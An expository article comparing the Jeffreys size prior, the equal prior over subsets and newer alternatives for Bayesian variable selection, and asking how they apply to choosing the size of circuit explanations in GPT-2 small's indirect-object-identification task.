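# Choosing the size of sparse explanations of neural networks: Jeffreys-type size priors against equal priors over subsets

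## Sparse explanations of networks and prior probabilities over subsets

A sparse explanation of a neural network accounts for one of its behaviours by naming a small subset of its parts. Such explanations come mostly from mechanistic interpretability, a branch of machine learning research that tries to reverse-engineer trained networks. A researcher removes parts of the network, checks whether the behaviour persists, and reports the parts that seem to matter. How many parts to report is a matter of judgement. Statisticians have struggled for decades with a similar problem called variable selection, in which they decide which of many measured variables to include in a regression that predicts some outcome.

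Choosing variables for a regression and choosing parts of a network for an explanation are both searches over subsets. With k candidates, each either in or out, there are 2^k possible subsets. Fourteen candidates give 16,384 subsets, few enough for a computer to score every one, but three hundred give more subsets than there are atoms in the observable universe. Data seldom distinguish clearly among so many subsets, so the result depends partly on each subset's prior probability, which is the probability an analyst assigns to it before seeing the data.

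For many years, regression analysts routinely gave every subset of variables the same prior probability. Berger, García-Donato and Pericchi (2026), in *On Model Prior Probabilities in Variable Selection*, recount that this practice favoured models that were far too large once genomics and other fields began to search vast numbers of candidates. Harold Jeffreys suggested a popular replacement, which divides probability evenly among the possible sizes, then evenly among the subsets of each size. Berger and colleagues find serious problems with that choice as well. Interpretability researchers run the same kind of search, but mostly use thresholds and sparsity targets rather than stated priors.

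### The running case: GPT-2 small and the right name

GPT-2 small is a language model with 124 million parameters. It is small by current standards but still the usual test bed for this work. *Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022) examined how it completes sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store ...", where the right continuation is "Mary". This task is called indirect object identification, or IOI. Across 100,000 such sentences, the model scored the right name above the wrong one 99.3% of the time. On average, the right name's logit, the raw score that a model converts into a probability, was 3.56 higher than the wrong name's.

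The model has 12 layers, each with 12 attention heads and one multilayer perceptron (MLP). An attention head moves information from one position in the text to another, and an MLP transforms the information at each position. Every head and MLP takes its input from a running total, called the residual stream, and adds its output to it. Because that input is a sum, a researcher can split it into the contributions of earlier parts and draw the model as a computation graph, with an edge from each part to each later part that receives its output.

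*Explanation Multiplicity* (Mahale, 2026) gives a formula for the number of edges. Each head has three separate inputs (query, key and value). Each input receives one contribution from the embedded text and 13 from every earlier layer, which makes 1 + 13b in layer b, counting from zero. This gives 31,320 edges across all heads and layers. The MLPs, which also receive contributions from the heads in their own layer, add 1,014, and the final output adds 157. The total is 32,491 edges, so the number of possible subsets of edges has 9,781 digits.

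A circuit is a subset of this graph that a researcher offers as the part producing a given behaviour. Wang and colleagues' circuit for IOI contains 26 attention heads. Some detect that "John" has occurred twice, others use that signal to steer attention away from "John", and a last group copies the remaining name to the output. Hadad, Katz and Bassan (2026) note in *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* that the nodes and edges of a computation graph depend on the level of detail the user picks. "Component" is a neutral word for anything an explanation can keep or leave out, whether an edge, a head or something finer.

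To test a circuit, a researcher ablates everything outside it by overwriting those components' outputs, then observes what changes. The crudest method replaces the outputs with zeros. Wang and colleagues found that zeros gave noisy results, perhaps because later components rely on the average output of earlier ones. They instead used each head's average output over sentences with three unrelated names, which preserves the grammar but erases the information about which name repeats. A third method uses the value from a run on a corrupted prompt. When this is done for a single edge, only the component at the receiving end gets the corrupted value, while everything else downstream still gets the original (Bhaskar, Wettig and colleagues, 2024, *Finding Transformer Circuits with Edge Pruning*).

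Faithfulness is how closely the network's output after this treatment matches its original output. The 26-head circuit kept 87% of the full model's logit gap. *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability* (Conmy, Mavor-Parker and colleagues, 2023) instead compared whole output distributions using the KL divergence, which measures how far one probability distribution is from another in nats (natural-logarithm units) and is zero when they are identical. Both scores depend on the ablation method as well as the circuit. *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust* (Miller, Chughtai and Saunders, 2024) showed that seemingly minor changes in that method change the score considerably.

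Miller and colleagues also repeat a point from earlier work that the entire network is the most faithful circuit. Faithfulness therefore gives no reason to stop adding components, so a separate criterion has to limit the circuit's size. Published circuits for this task differ widely in size. He, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *The price of knowing how a network computes*, scored all 16,384 subsets of the 14 most influential heads. For each subset, they replaced the heads' outputs at the last word with outputs from a second sentence that has a different answer, and counted how often the model switched to that answer. Three heads were enough to make it switch more than 90% of the time, but no pair among all 144 heads was. Chen, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *All Circuits Lead to Rome*, report a subset of 1,158 edges, 3.56% of the graph, that gets every test sentence right when all other edges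 are set to zero.

These results are compatible because the searches had different goals. He et al. looked for heads that suffice to carry the answer at the final step, while Wang et al. looked for every head that helps produce it, including backup heads that take over only when an ablation disables the usual ones. The number of components that do IOI therefore depends on what counts as a component and what counts as doing the task.

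Features are a finer unit than heads. A feature is a direction in the network's activations that researchers treat as one unit of meaning. Researchers usually find features with a sparse autoencoder, an auxiliary network that learns to reconstruct each activation vector as a combination of a few entries from a large dictionary. One widely used autoencoder for GPT-2 small turns the 768 numbers at a single layer into 24,576 features. *Automatically Identifying Local and Global Circuits with Linear Computation Graphs* (2024) traced IOI through such features and found close agreement with the circuits built from heads, so the choice of unit need not change the account of how the model does the task, although it does change k.

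### Bayes' rule over subsets

Write S for a subset, d for the number of components or variables in it, and D for the data. Bayes' rule says that the posterior probability of S, its probability after the data are in, is proportional to a product:

P(S | D) ∝ P(S) × P(D | S)

The first factor is the prior, and the second is the marginal likelihood. In regression, a list of variables makes no prediction until each variable has a coefficient. The coefficients are unknown, so the marginal likelihood averages the probability of the data over all their possible values. When there are thousands of subsets, each one often has a tiny posterior probability. Scott and Berger (2010), in *Bayes and Empirical-Bayes Multiplicity Adjustment in the Variable-Selection Problem*, find inclusion probabilities more useful in that situation. A variable's inclusion probability is the sum of the posterior probabilities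 of all the subsets that contain it.

Berger and colleagues confine themselves to priors that depend on size alone, which all take the form

P(S) = M(d) / (number of subsets of size d)

An analyst picks any distribution M over the sizes from 0 to k, where M(d) is the total probability of size d, and divides M(d) equally among the k! / (d! (k − d)!) subsets of that size. The equal prior and Jeffreys's proposal both have this form and differ only in M. The form assumes that no candidate looks more promising than another at the outset. This is a strong assumption for a network, since someone who has read Wang and colleagues would favour particular heads in the later layers, but it isolates the question of size.

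Suppose now that an analyst has a subset S of size d and considers adding one more component, giving S⁺. Dividing Bayes' rule for S⁺ by Bayes' rule for S, and cancelling factorials, gives the posterior odds:

P(S⁺ | D) / P(S | D) = [M(d+1) / M(d)] × [(d+1) / (k − d)] × [P(D | S⁺) / P(D | S)]

This is plain algebra from the two formulas above, but it pulls apart considerations that a single "sparsity penalty" runs together. The first bracket is an opinion about sizes. The second depends on how many candidates there were to choose from. Only the third involves the data. (Under the equal prior the first two cancel exactly, which is where the trouble with that prior starts.)

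### Two penalties that are easy to confuse

The third bracket, the Bayes factor, already penalizes complexity. A regression with an extra coefficient spreads its probability over a wider range of data, because the coefficient could take many values. It therefore assigns less probability to the observed data, unless the extra variable improves the fit enough to compensate. Statisticians call this the Ockham effect, and it occurs under any prior over subsets.

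As Scott and Berger explain, the Ockham effect cannot protect against searching too widely, because the Bayes factor compares two fixed models and stays the same however many other candidates the analyst searches. A wider search turns up more useless candidates that look good by luck. The prior therefore has to supply the multiplicity correction, a penalty that grows with the number of candidates. This correction enters through the second bracket in the formula above. Suppose M is equal for sizes three and four, and a fourth component is added to a subset of three. With 14 candidates, the larger subset becomes as probable as the smaller one at a Bayes factor of 2.75, or about 1 nat of evidence. With 32,491 candidates, this takes a Bayes factor of about 8,100, or 9 nats.

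A search over many features can flag many of them by chance. Moghadasi and Ghaderi (2026), in *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations*, tested which of the 24,576 features at one layer of GPT-2 small respond differently when the model fails at IOI. (They count 79.7% of their 300 prompts as successes, far below 99.3%, because they require the model to write the right name, not merely to prefer it to the other one.) Even if no feature were related to failure, a 5% significance threshold would flag around 1,200 of them. After a standard correction for the number of tests, 146 features remained significant.

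Multiplicity correction guards against chance correlations but not against real correlations that play no causal part. The strongest feature to survive the correction has the automatic label "cryptographic keys" and responds to prompts in which someone hands over "the keys", nearly all of which the model gets wrong. Deleting the feature did not repair the errors (accuracy on those prompts went from 6.7% to 4.4%), and the feature ranked first in only one of five random samples of prompts.

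The Ockham effect requires averaging over unknown coefficients, but a circuit has none of its own, because methods such as Bhaskar and colleagues' freeze the trained weights and decide only which edges to keep. It is therefore unclear what, if anything, takes the place of the marginal likelihood, and much of the case for applying a regression prior to networks depends on the answer.

### Three jobs for a preference about size

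People may prefer small subsets for quite different reasons. One is to express a belief about how many parts matter. Berger and colleagues give the example of testing 1,000,000 genes for a link to a disease. The equal prior puts about 95% of its probability on between 499,000 and 501,000 influential genes, which hardly any geneticist believes. Evidence can test this kind of belief, and some now exists for networks. When He and colleagues repeated their IOI analysis on ten training runs of another small model, Pythia-160m, one head sufficed in two runs, two heads in four and three heads in three. In the last run, the smallest sufficient set they found had five heads. This is the right kind of evidence for a general M(d), but ten runs of one model on one task provide only weak support.

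A preference for smaller explanations can also limit false inclusions. Conmy and colleagues use two tests of a circuit-finding method, one of which is whether it avoids components that take no part in the behaviour. To limit false inclusions, the preference must become stricter as the number of candidate components grows, even if the analyst's opinion about the true number of components does not change.

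The remaining purpose of a size penalty is to account for the reader's effort. Hadad and colleagues describe it as common convention that smaller circuits are easier to interpret. That may well be true, but as a fact about readers it would hold even if a researcher knew for certain that 400 edges take part in IOI. The researcher might still publish the 40 most important and state how much faithfulness the shorter list loses. Hahn and Carvalho (2014), in *Decoupling shrinkage and selection in Bayesian linear models*, argue similarly for regression that an analyst who selects variables in order to communicate concisely can do so after the inference, whatever the prior was. *A Bayesian decision-theoretic approach to sparse estimation* (2025) develops the idea by putting the sparsity penalty in the loss function, which specifies how heavily different errors count, and setting the penalty's strength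 by how much predictive power the sparser answer loses.

*Evaluating Explanations* (Ayonrinde and Jaburi, 2025) lists an explanation's prior probability and its simplicity as distinct virtues, which fits the division here between truth and convenience. It also distinguishes counting an explanation's parts from measuring the length of its description. But it defines every such virtue as a reliable indicator of truth, so on its account a simpler explanation is also more likely to be true. That seems doubtful as a general rule for circuits. The true account of IOI in GPT-2 small includes backup heads, and leaving them out makes the account shorter but not more accurate.

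A researcher who lowers the prior probability of large circuits just to make the diagram readable will get low inclusion probabilities for the omitted components, and other people will take those numbers as evidence that the components do nothing.

In regression, Jeffreys's remedy became popular mainly because it guards against false inclusions, which it does by treating every size as equally likely. Whether it carries over to networks depends on whether that assumption is defensible for circuits, and on whether useless components get into circuits the way useless variables get into regressions. It also depends on how much the preference for small circuits was ever based on their being more probable, since a prior shouldn't penalize a circuit for taking longer to read.

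## How equal priors favour large subsets, and Jeffreys's correction

Giving every subset the same prior probability strongly favours some subset sizes over others, although it looks neutral. The effect gets stronger as the number of candidates grows.

The equal prior assigns each subset of the k candidates the probability 1/2^k, which is also the probability of any particular sequence of k fair coin tosses. It therefore treats each candidate's membership as a separate fair coin toss, and the size of the subset as the number of heads. The mean size is k/2. Each toss adds a variance of 1/4, so the total variance is k/4 and the standard deviation is half the square root of k.

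With ten candidates, the prior size has a mean of 5 and a standard deviation of 1.6, which leaves most sizes plausible. But the standard deviation grows much more slowly than the mean as candidates are added. For the 32,491 edges of GPT-2 small, the mean is about 16,245 and the standard deviation about 90, so about 95% of the probability falls on circuits with between 16,070 and 16,420 edges. Conmy and colleagues' edge-level version of Wang and colleagues' IOI circuit has 1,041 edges, about 169 standard deviations below the mean. The equal prior gives all circuits of that size a combined probability below 10^−7,700.

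Under this prior, a single circuit of 1,041 edges has the same probability as a single circuit of 16,245 edges. The middle sizes receive most of the total probability only because there are far more subsets of those sizes.

Strong enough data can overcome the prior, but under an equal prior even weak evidence is enough to add a component. The two prior terms in the posterior-odds formula cancel, so a larger subset becomes more probable than a smaller one as soon as the Bayes factor in its favour exceeds 1. Scott and Berger point out that when the candidate variables are uncorrelated, the search amounts to k independent tests, each starting from even odds. The number of false inclusions therefore grows in proportion to the number of useless variables.

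### Why a biased coin does not help

An obvious repair is to replace the fair coin with a biased one. If each candidate has the same inclusion probability p, independently of the others, a subset of size d has prior probability

P(S) = p^d (1 − p)^(k − d)

and the prior odds against adding one more component are (1 − p)/p. With p = 0.01 those odds are 99 to 1, or 4.6 nats. This is much stricter than even odds, but it stays the same however many candidates the analyst searches. If one useless variable in 2,000 gets past the new threshold, a search over 2,000 of them yields one false inclusion and a search over 200,000 yields a hundred. An analyst can of course lower p by hand as k grows, to match a belief about how many variables matter. What Scott and Berger rule out is a value of p chosen without regard to the number of candidates.

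Moreno, Girón and Casella (2015), in *Posterior Model Consistency in Variable Selection as the Model Dimension Grows*, proved a precise version of this for linear regression. With any fixed p, the posterior probability of the true subset approaches 1 as the number of observations, n, increases if the number of candidates, k, grows more slowly than the square root of n, but not if k grows as fast as that or faster. Their explanation is that fixing p assumes too much about the share of variables that belong. When k is large, nearly all the prior probability sits on subsets containing about a fraction p of the candidates.

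A rough calculation explains the square root. In a regression, the Ockham effect multiplies the odds of a subset that adds one useless variable to the true subset by about 1/√n. There are k − d such subsets. Under a fixed p, each has prior odds of p/(1 − p) relative to the true subset, so their combined posterior odds relative to it are proportional to (k − d)/√n. These odds go to zero only if k grows more slowly than √n.

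### Two derivations of the Jeffreys size prior

According to Scott and Berger, Jeffreys seems to have been the first to see that the prior over models has to make this adjustment. He called it "correcting for selection" and discussed it in his book *Theory of Probability*, first published in 1939. He made several suggestions for different kinds of problem, and the one that became popular for variable selection starts by assigning prior probabilities to subset sizes.

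There are k + 1 possible sizes, from 0 to k. Give each size the probability 1/(k+1), then divide that equally among the subsets of the size. Since there are k! / (d! (k − d)!) subsets of size d, each one receives

P(S) = [1/(k+1)] × [d! (k − d)! / k!] = d! (k − d)! / (k+1)!

This is the Jeffreys size prior. In the earlier notation for priors that depend only on size, it sets M(d) = 1/(k+1) for every d.

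The second derivation goes back to the biased coin but treats its bias as unknown. Every candidate has the same inclusion probability p, and the analyst considers all values of p between 0 and 1 equally likely. The prior probability of a subset of size d is then the average of p^d (1 − p)^(k − d) over all those values:

P(S) = ∫₀¹ p^d (1 − p)^(k − d) dp

Integration by parts shows that this integral, I(d), equals I(d − 1) × d / (k − d + 1). Starting from I(0) = 1/(k + 1) and applying this relation d times gives d! (k − d)! / (k + 1)!, the same formula as before.

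We can see why the two agree without doing the integral by placing k + 1 points at random on a line from 0 to 1. The position of one point is p, and each of the other k points represents a candidate, which is included if its point lies to the left of p. Given p, each candidate is therefore included with probability p, independently of the others. The number included depends only on where p ranks among the k + 1 points. Every rank is equally likely, so every size from 0 to k is too.

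The name can mislead, because statisticians usually mean something else by "the Jeffreys prior". *Harold Jeffreys's Theory of Probability Revisited* (Robert, Chopin and Rousseau, 2008) describes a general rule from the same book for deriving a prior from Fisher information, a measure of how much an observation reveals about an unknown parameter. For a coin with bias p, this rule gives the Beta(1/2, 1/2) distribution, which favours values of p near 0 and 1. With ten candidates, that distribution would give the empty subset a prior probability of 17.6%, compared with 9.1% under the Jeffreys size prior.

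Moreno and colleagues call the size prior the hierarchical uniform prior, and many papers call it the beta-binomial prior with parameters 1 and 1, because it comes from a uniform distribution on p. It is the default for variable selection in the software package *BayesVarSel* (Garcia-Donato and Forte, 2018), under the name "ScottBerger". It remains in regular use. *Bayesian variable and hazard structure selection in the General Hazard model* (2026) recommends a uniform distribution on p as the default for choosing variables in survival analysis, and *On the Choice of Model Space Priors and Multiplicity Control* (2025) counts the beta-binomial family among the most common choices in practice.

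### The two priors with ten candidates

A set of ten candidates has 1,024 subsets, and the equal prior gives each subset a probability of 1/1,024. The Jeffreys size prior gives each of the 11 possible sizes, from 0 to 10, a total probability of 1/11, which is split equally among the subsets of that size.

| Size d | Subsets of this size | Equal prior, each subset | Equal prior, whole size | Jeffreys size prior, each subset | Jeffreys odds against adding one more |
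|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1/1024 | 0.1% | 1/11 | 10 |
| 1 | 10 | 1/1024 | 1.0% | 1/110 | 4.5 |
| 2 | 45 | 1/1024 | 4.4% | 1/495 | 2.67 |
| 3 | 120 | 1/1024 | 11.7% | 1/1320 | 1.75 |
| 4 | 210 | 1/1024 | 20.5% | 1/2310 | 1.2 |
| 5 | 252 | 1/1024 | 24.6% | 1/2772 | 0.83 |
| 6 | 210 | 1/1024 | 20.5% | 1/2310 | 0.57 |
| 7 | 120 | 1/1024 | 11.7% | 1/1320 | 0.38 |
| 8 | 45 | 1/1024 | 4.4% | 1/495 | 0.22 |
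| 9 | 10 | 1/1024 | 1.0% | 1/110 | 0.1 |
| 10 | 1 | 1/1024 | 0.1% | 1/11 | – |

The empty subset, which statisticians call the null model, is 93 times as probable under the Jeffreys size prior as under the equal prior, while each five-variable subset is 2.7 times less probable. The table is symmetric, so the full set of ten gains exactly as much as the empty one. The Jeffreys size prior moves probability from the middle sizes, which contain the most subsets, to both the smallest and largest sizes, so the common description of it as favouring small models is only half right.

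Scott and Berger note something else that looks odd at first. Under both priors, each individual variable has a prior inclusion probability of exactly one half. Someone who asked only about one variable at a time could not tell the priors apart. They differ in what the analyst learns about one variable from the others. Under the equal prior the coin tosses are independent, so finding that 98 variables are useless leaves the 99th at one half. Under the Jeffreys size prior, those 98 failures are evidence that p is low. If an analyst has settled the status of m candidates and s of them are in, dividing one value of the subset formula by another gives the probability that the next candidate is in:

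(s + 1) / (m + 2)

This is Laplace's rule of succession. The probability it gives starts at 1/2 when nothing is known and falls to 1/100 after 98 failures. The multiplicity correction works through this dependence on past failures, so useless candidates raise the standard of evidence for the rest.

### The prior odds against one more component

The last column of the table follows from the posterior-odds formula. Under the Jeffreys size prior every size is equally probable, so the first bracket equals 1. The prior odds against adding a component to a subset of size d are then the second bracket turned upside down:

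P(S) / P(S⁺) = (k − d) / (d + 1)

The larger subset is more probable than the smaller one only if the Bayes factor in favour of the extra component exceeds this number. The rule of succession gives the same answer with m = k − 1 and s = d.

The penalty is largest for the first variable added. In Scott and Berger's example with 30 candidates, the odds are 30 to 1 against the first variable but only 2.1 to 1 against the tenth. With 60 candidates, they rise to 60 to 1 and 5.1 to 1. (Scott and Berger put the last figure at about four, but the formula gives 5.1.) In GPT-2 small, the odds against the first edge are 32,491 to 1, or 10.4 nats. The odds against adding an edge to a circuit of 1,041 edges are about 30 to 1, or 3.4 nats.

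The formula also explains the other half of Moreno and colleagues' theorem, that the Jeffreys size prior succeeds even when k grows in proportion to n. Around a true subset of size d there are k − d subsets with one useless extra variable. Under this prior, each has prior odds of (d + 1)/(k − d) relative to the true one, so k − d cancels and their combined posterior odds are roughly (d + 1)/√n. These odds still depend on the size of the true subset, and Womack and Taylor-Rodríguez (2026), in *Bayesian Multiplicity Correction in the Probabilistic Forward Stepwise Framework*, object that the prior accounts for the number of subsets without penalizing size itself.

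Their objection is easy to see for larger subsets. The ratio (k − d)/(d + 1) falls below 1 once d is greater than (k − 1)/2, so beyond about half the candidates the prior favours adding more. The last component added gets a bonus of k to 1, as large as the penalty on the first. Scott and Berger observe that if only large models fit the data well, the multiplicity penalty becomes a "multiplicity advantage".

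This is consistent with the prior's assumptions. If most of the candidates examined so far belong, p is probably high and the next one probably belongs too. Whether it is sensible depends on why the large subsets fit well. Berger and colleagues describe a regression in which, to their surprise, the full model ranked first. There is a similar risk with circuits, because the whole network always reproduces its own output.

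### Ten real variables among up to ninety useless ones

Scott and Berger tested the correction on simulated data, where they knew which variables were real. They generated 100 variables from a standard normal distribution. Ten had non-zero coefficients, ranging in size from 0.07 to 1.08, and the other 90 had coefficients of zero. They analysed the ten real variables together with 1, 10, 40 or all 90 of the others. With 11 or 20 candidates, they scored every subset. With 50 or 100, they ran five million steps of a random search that concentrates on promising subsets.

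They counted a useless variable as a false positive if its posterior inclusion probability exceeded one half. Selecting variables by that threshold gives the median-probability model. The three strongest real variables, with coefficients of −1.08, −0.84 and −0.74, had inclusion probabilities of 98% or 99% under both priors in every search. The table shows the inclusion probabilities of the other seven, in percent, with the false positives in the bottom row.

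| True coefficient | Equal, 1 useless | Equal, 10 | Equal, 40 | Equal, 90 | Jeffreys, 1 useless | Jeffreys, 10 | Jeffreys, 40 | Jeffreys, 90 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| +0.63 | 99 | 99 | 99 | 99 | 99 | 99 | 92 | 73 |
| −0.51 | 97 | 97 | 99 | 99 | 91 | 94 | 71 | 34 |
| +0.41 | 92 | 91 | 99 | 99 | 96 | 86 | 56 | 22 |
| +0.35 | 77 | 77 | 99 | 99 | 89 | 68 | 30 | 5 |
| −0.30 | 29 | 28 | 28 | 12 | 55 | 24 | 4 | 0 |
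| +0.18 | 26 | 28 | 24 | 27 | 51 | 25 | 3 | 1 |
| +0.07 | 21 | 24 | 5 | 1 | 45 | 21 | 3 | 1 |
| **False positives** | 0 | 2 | 5 | 10 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

As the number of useless variables increased, the equal prior produced 0, 2, 5 and 10 false positives, and the Jeffreys size prior produced 0, 1, 0 and 0. In the largest search, 17 variables were selected under the equal prior, 10 of them useless, compared with four under the Jeffreys size prior, all of them real.

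The Jeffreys size prior also missed six real variables. With 90 useless variables, the real effect of +0.41 had an inclusion probability of 99% under the equal prior and only 22% under the Jeffreys size prior. The effect of −0.51 fell from 99% to 34%. An analyst who cares more about missing a real variable than about reporting a useless one could reasonably prefer the equal prior's longer list, although more than half of the variables on it are useless.

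The Jeffreys size prior caused only part of that loss. Scott and Berger also ran an "oracle" analysis that fixed p at the true share of real variables, which is unknown in practice. With 90 useless variables, the oracle gave the +0.41 effect a probability of only 35%, so any analyst with a realistic view of the odds would have struggled to find it. The oracle barely kept the −0.51 effect, at 52%. The prior-odds formula may explain why the Jeffreys size prior was stricter. The oracle's odds against adding a variable are always 9 to 1, but the Jeffreys odds against adding one to a subset of four out of 100 are 96/5, or about 19 to 1. When weak effects go undetected, the apparent share of real variables drops, which makes the remaining weak effects harder to detect.

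The bonus helped in the columns with a single useless variable, because ten of the eleven candidates, well over half, are real. The Jeffreys size prior gave the weakest effects more support than the equal prior did. The −0.30 effect rose from 29% under the equal prior to 55% under the Jeffreys prior, and the +0.18 effect rose from 26% to 51%. As a result, the Jeffreys prior selected nine real variables and the equal prior selected seven.

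Under the equal prior, adding useless variables sometimes made real ones look more certain, a result Scott and Berger call bizarre. The inclusion probability of the +0.35 effect rose from 77% to 99%. The useless variables included in the model probably absorbed some of the random noise, so what remained fitted the real effects too closely. High inclusion probabilities from a large uncorrected search are therefore weak evidence of real effects.

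All these numbers come from one simulated data set, so the exact counts could easily have differed by one or two. The pattern is more reliable, because the theory predicts that false positives under the equal prior rise in proportion to the number of useless candidates.

Another way to learn p, called empirical Bayes, is to find the value that makes the data most probable and treat it as known. In the simulation it did about as well as the Jeffreys size prior, with 0, 1, 1 and 0 false positives. But Scott and Berger proved that it can give a single model probability 1 when the data don't justify that certainty. The probability of the data for a given p is a weighted average of the subsets' marginal likelihoods, so it cannot exceed the largest of them. If the null model has the largest, setting p = 0 puts all the weight on it and reaches that maximum. The null model then gets probability 1,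 even if the next-best subset's marginal likelihood is almost as large. The same happens at p = 1 if the full model has the largest. The Jeffreys size prior avoids this false certainty by averaging over p.

### Ozone and genes

The choice of prior matters more on some real datasets than on others. Scott and Berger analysed ozone levels near Los Angeles using 65 candidate effects: ten atmospheric variables, their squares and their pairwise products. Of the 17 effects they list, the correction made 14 less probable and two more probable, and left one unchanged. Only the first variable crossed the threshold of one half, falling from 83% to 42%, which reduced the number of selected effects from seven to six. The correction mostly changed how confident an analyst should be about the effects.

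The contrast is much sharper in a gene-association study by García-Donato and Steel (2021), which Berger and colleagues summarize. Of the 4,088 candidate genes, one had a posterior inclusion probability of 0.97 under the Jeffreys size prior, and 97% had probabilities below 0.005. Under the equal prior, most inclusion probabilities stayed close to 0.5, as though about half of the genes might be important.

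Nobody knows the true answer for these genes, so the study cannot show that the single gene is the right one, but it does show that the data had almost no influence under the equal prior. Under that prior, the expected number of included genes is about 2,044, plus or minus 32, and Berger and colleagues note that the posterior largely reproduced it. An inclusion probability of 0.5 in that analysis mostly reflects the prior probability of 0.5, so a biologist learns almost nothing about the gene from it. The 0.97 is more informative because the data had to overcome a strong prior. Compared with the null model alone, a single gene starts at odds of 4,088 to 1 against, and reaching 0.97 from there takes a Bayes factor of about 130,000.

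## Choosing a prior on size when Jeffreys's own choice fails

The Jeffreys size prior gives the full model the same probability as the null model, 1/(k+1), because each is the only subset of its size. Berger and colleagues found a real data set in which this made the full model the most probable. The data are from a Spanish study of childhood obesity, with 591 observations and 47 candidate variables, including diet, exercise, screen time and the parents' weight. They analysed the data under eight priors over subsets, keeping everything else the same. For each prior, they reported the number of variables in the highest-probability model and in the median-probability model, which contains every variable whose inclusion probability is at least one half.

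| Prior over subsets | Highest-probability model | Median-probability model |
|---|---|---|
| Jeffreys size prior | 47 | 16 |
| Harmonic | 47 | 16 |
| Equal | 15 | 16 |
| Half-k | 12 | 16 |
| Half-p | 12 | 14 |
| Beta(1,2) | 12 | 16 |
| Hierarchical beta | 12 | 16 |
| CMG (Casella, Moreno and Girón) | 8 | 10 |

Berger and colleagues regard a 47-variable model of obesity as scientifically untenable, and they blame the prior probability of 1/48 that the Jeffreys size prior gives the full model. The roughly 52 billion 12-variable subsets split the same total equally, so the full model starts out about 52 billion times as probable as any one of them.

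The other rows show roughly how strong the evidence against the full model was. Each prior treats all subsets of the same size equally, so the best 12-variable subset is the same under every prior. Under the Beta(1,2) prior, the full model is 1.5 billion times as probable as that subset before seeing the data, but less probable afterwards. Under the harmonic prior, it is 14 billion times as probable beforehand and remains more probable afterwards. The Bayes factor in favour of the 12-variable subset is therefore between 1.5 billion and 14 billion. That is very strong evidence by ordinary standards, but it was not enough to offset prior odds of 52 billion to 1 in favour of the full model.

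The median-probability model hardly changed because the full model, though the most probable subset, was not very probable. Every variable belongs to the full model, so each variable's inclusion probability is at least the full model's posterior probability. Two variables had inclusion probabilities of only 0.20 under the Jeffreys size prior, so the full model's posterior probability was at most about 0.20. Thirty-one of the 47 variables had inclusion probabilities between 0.20 and 0.44, so the median-probability model leaves them out.

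Most inclusion probabilities also changed little across the priors. Those for having an obese mother and having an obese father stayed at 0.99 or above under all eight. The CMG prior was the exception. For example, the inclusion probability of birth weight was 0.84 under the Jeffreys size prior but 0.46 under the CMG prior. Berger and colleagues see this stability as another reason to prefer the median-probability model. That model would have given a sensible answer under seven of the eight priors, including the one that failed, so much of the problem came from reporting the single most probable subset.

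The prior is still partly at fault. Berger and colleagues object that a 47-variable model contradicts what scientists believed about obesity beforehand, but a prior is supposed to express those beliefs. The Jeffreys size prior gives a probability of 1 in 48 to the model in which all 47 variables matter. If nobody gave that model such a high probability beforehand, the prior did not describe anyone's beliefs.

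### Weak and strong parsimony

Berger and colleagues define two requirements that a prior favouring small models might meet. Weak parsimony means that the total probability of a size never rises as the size increases:

M(d+1) ≤ M(d) for every d

Strong parsimony means that a single subset never becomes more probable when it gains a variable:

P(S⁺) ≤ P(S) for every S and every S⁺ that adds one variable to it

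The Jeffreys size prior just satisfies weak parsimony, since all its size totals are equal. It violates strong parsimony, because beyond half the candidates each further variable makes a subset more probable. The equal prior just satisfies strong parsimony, since all its subsets are equally probable, but it violates weak parsimony because its size totals rise until d reaches k/2. (In their conclusion, Berger and colleagues say the equal prior violates strong parsimony, but this must be a slip for weak parsimony, as their table confirms.) Of the eight priors, only Half-p and Half-k satisfy both requirements. Beta(1,2), harmonic, hierarchical beta and CMG satisfy only weak parsimony.

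With 47 candidate variables, strong parsimony requires the full model to be no more probable than any subset of 23. There are 16 trillion such subsets, and their probabilities cannot add up to more than 1, so the full model's probability is at most 1 in 16 trillion. Any prior with this property practically rules out the possibility that every candidate matters. That seems acceptable for 47 questionnaire items. It would be a stranger assumption for five quantities that a physicist picked from theory, but with five candidates the same argument only limits the full model's probability to 1 in 10.

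### Three replacements

Berger and colleagues could not settle on one prior for general use. They recommend neither the equal prior nor the Jeffreys size prior. The choice they offer instead depends on how strictly the analyst wants to treat large models.

The Half-p prior treats the common inclusion probability p as unknown, as the Jeffreys size prior does, but allows it to go only slightly above one half:

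P(S) = [2k/(k+1)] × ∫ p^d (1 − p)^(k − d) dp, with p running from 0 to (k+1)/(2k)

They chose the upper limit (k+1)/(2k) so that when there is only one candidate, it has even odds of being included. This limit also makes half-p the widest uniform distribution starting at zero that keeps strong parsimony. For priors that average over p, they prove that if strong parsimony fails anywhere, it fails at the last variable, so it is enough to compare the full model with a subset that lacks one variable. If p is uniform between 0 and c, these two are equally probable when c^k/k = 2c^(k+1)/(k+1), which gives c = (k+1)/(2k).

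The Beta(1,2) prior lets p take any value from 0 to 1 but gives it the density 2(1 − p), so that low values are more probable. Averaging over p gives

P(S) = 2 d! (k − d + 1)! / (k + 2)!

The size totals fall in a straight line, from 2/(k+2) for the null model to 2/((k+1)(k+2)) for the full one.

The harmonic prior sets the size totals directly, making each proportional to 1/(d+1):

P(S) = [1/((d+1) H)] × [d! (k − d)! / k!], where H = 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/(k+1)

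Berger and colleagues say this prior falls almost as slowly with size as a distribution can. In the obesity study, using it led to the selection of all 47 variables. They concede there that it may not be parsimonious enough, but they still include it among their recommendations.

Berger and colleagues keep it because of how one variable's prior inclusion probability should respond when the analyst adds more candidates. Under Half-p this probability settles at about 0.25, and under Beta(1,2) it is always one third. Under the harmonic prior it falls from 0.33 with one candidate to 0.24 with 20 and 0.17 with 200, and continues towards zero. They argue that if every candidate has a scientific case behind it, adding more should not make the existing ones less credible. Adding mostly junk should make them less credible. A list of all 32,491 edges in GPT-2 small is closer to the junk case, since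 it comes from enumerating the graph and nobody has vetted the entries.

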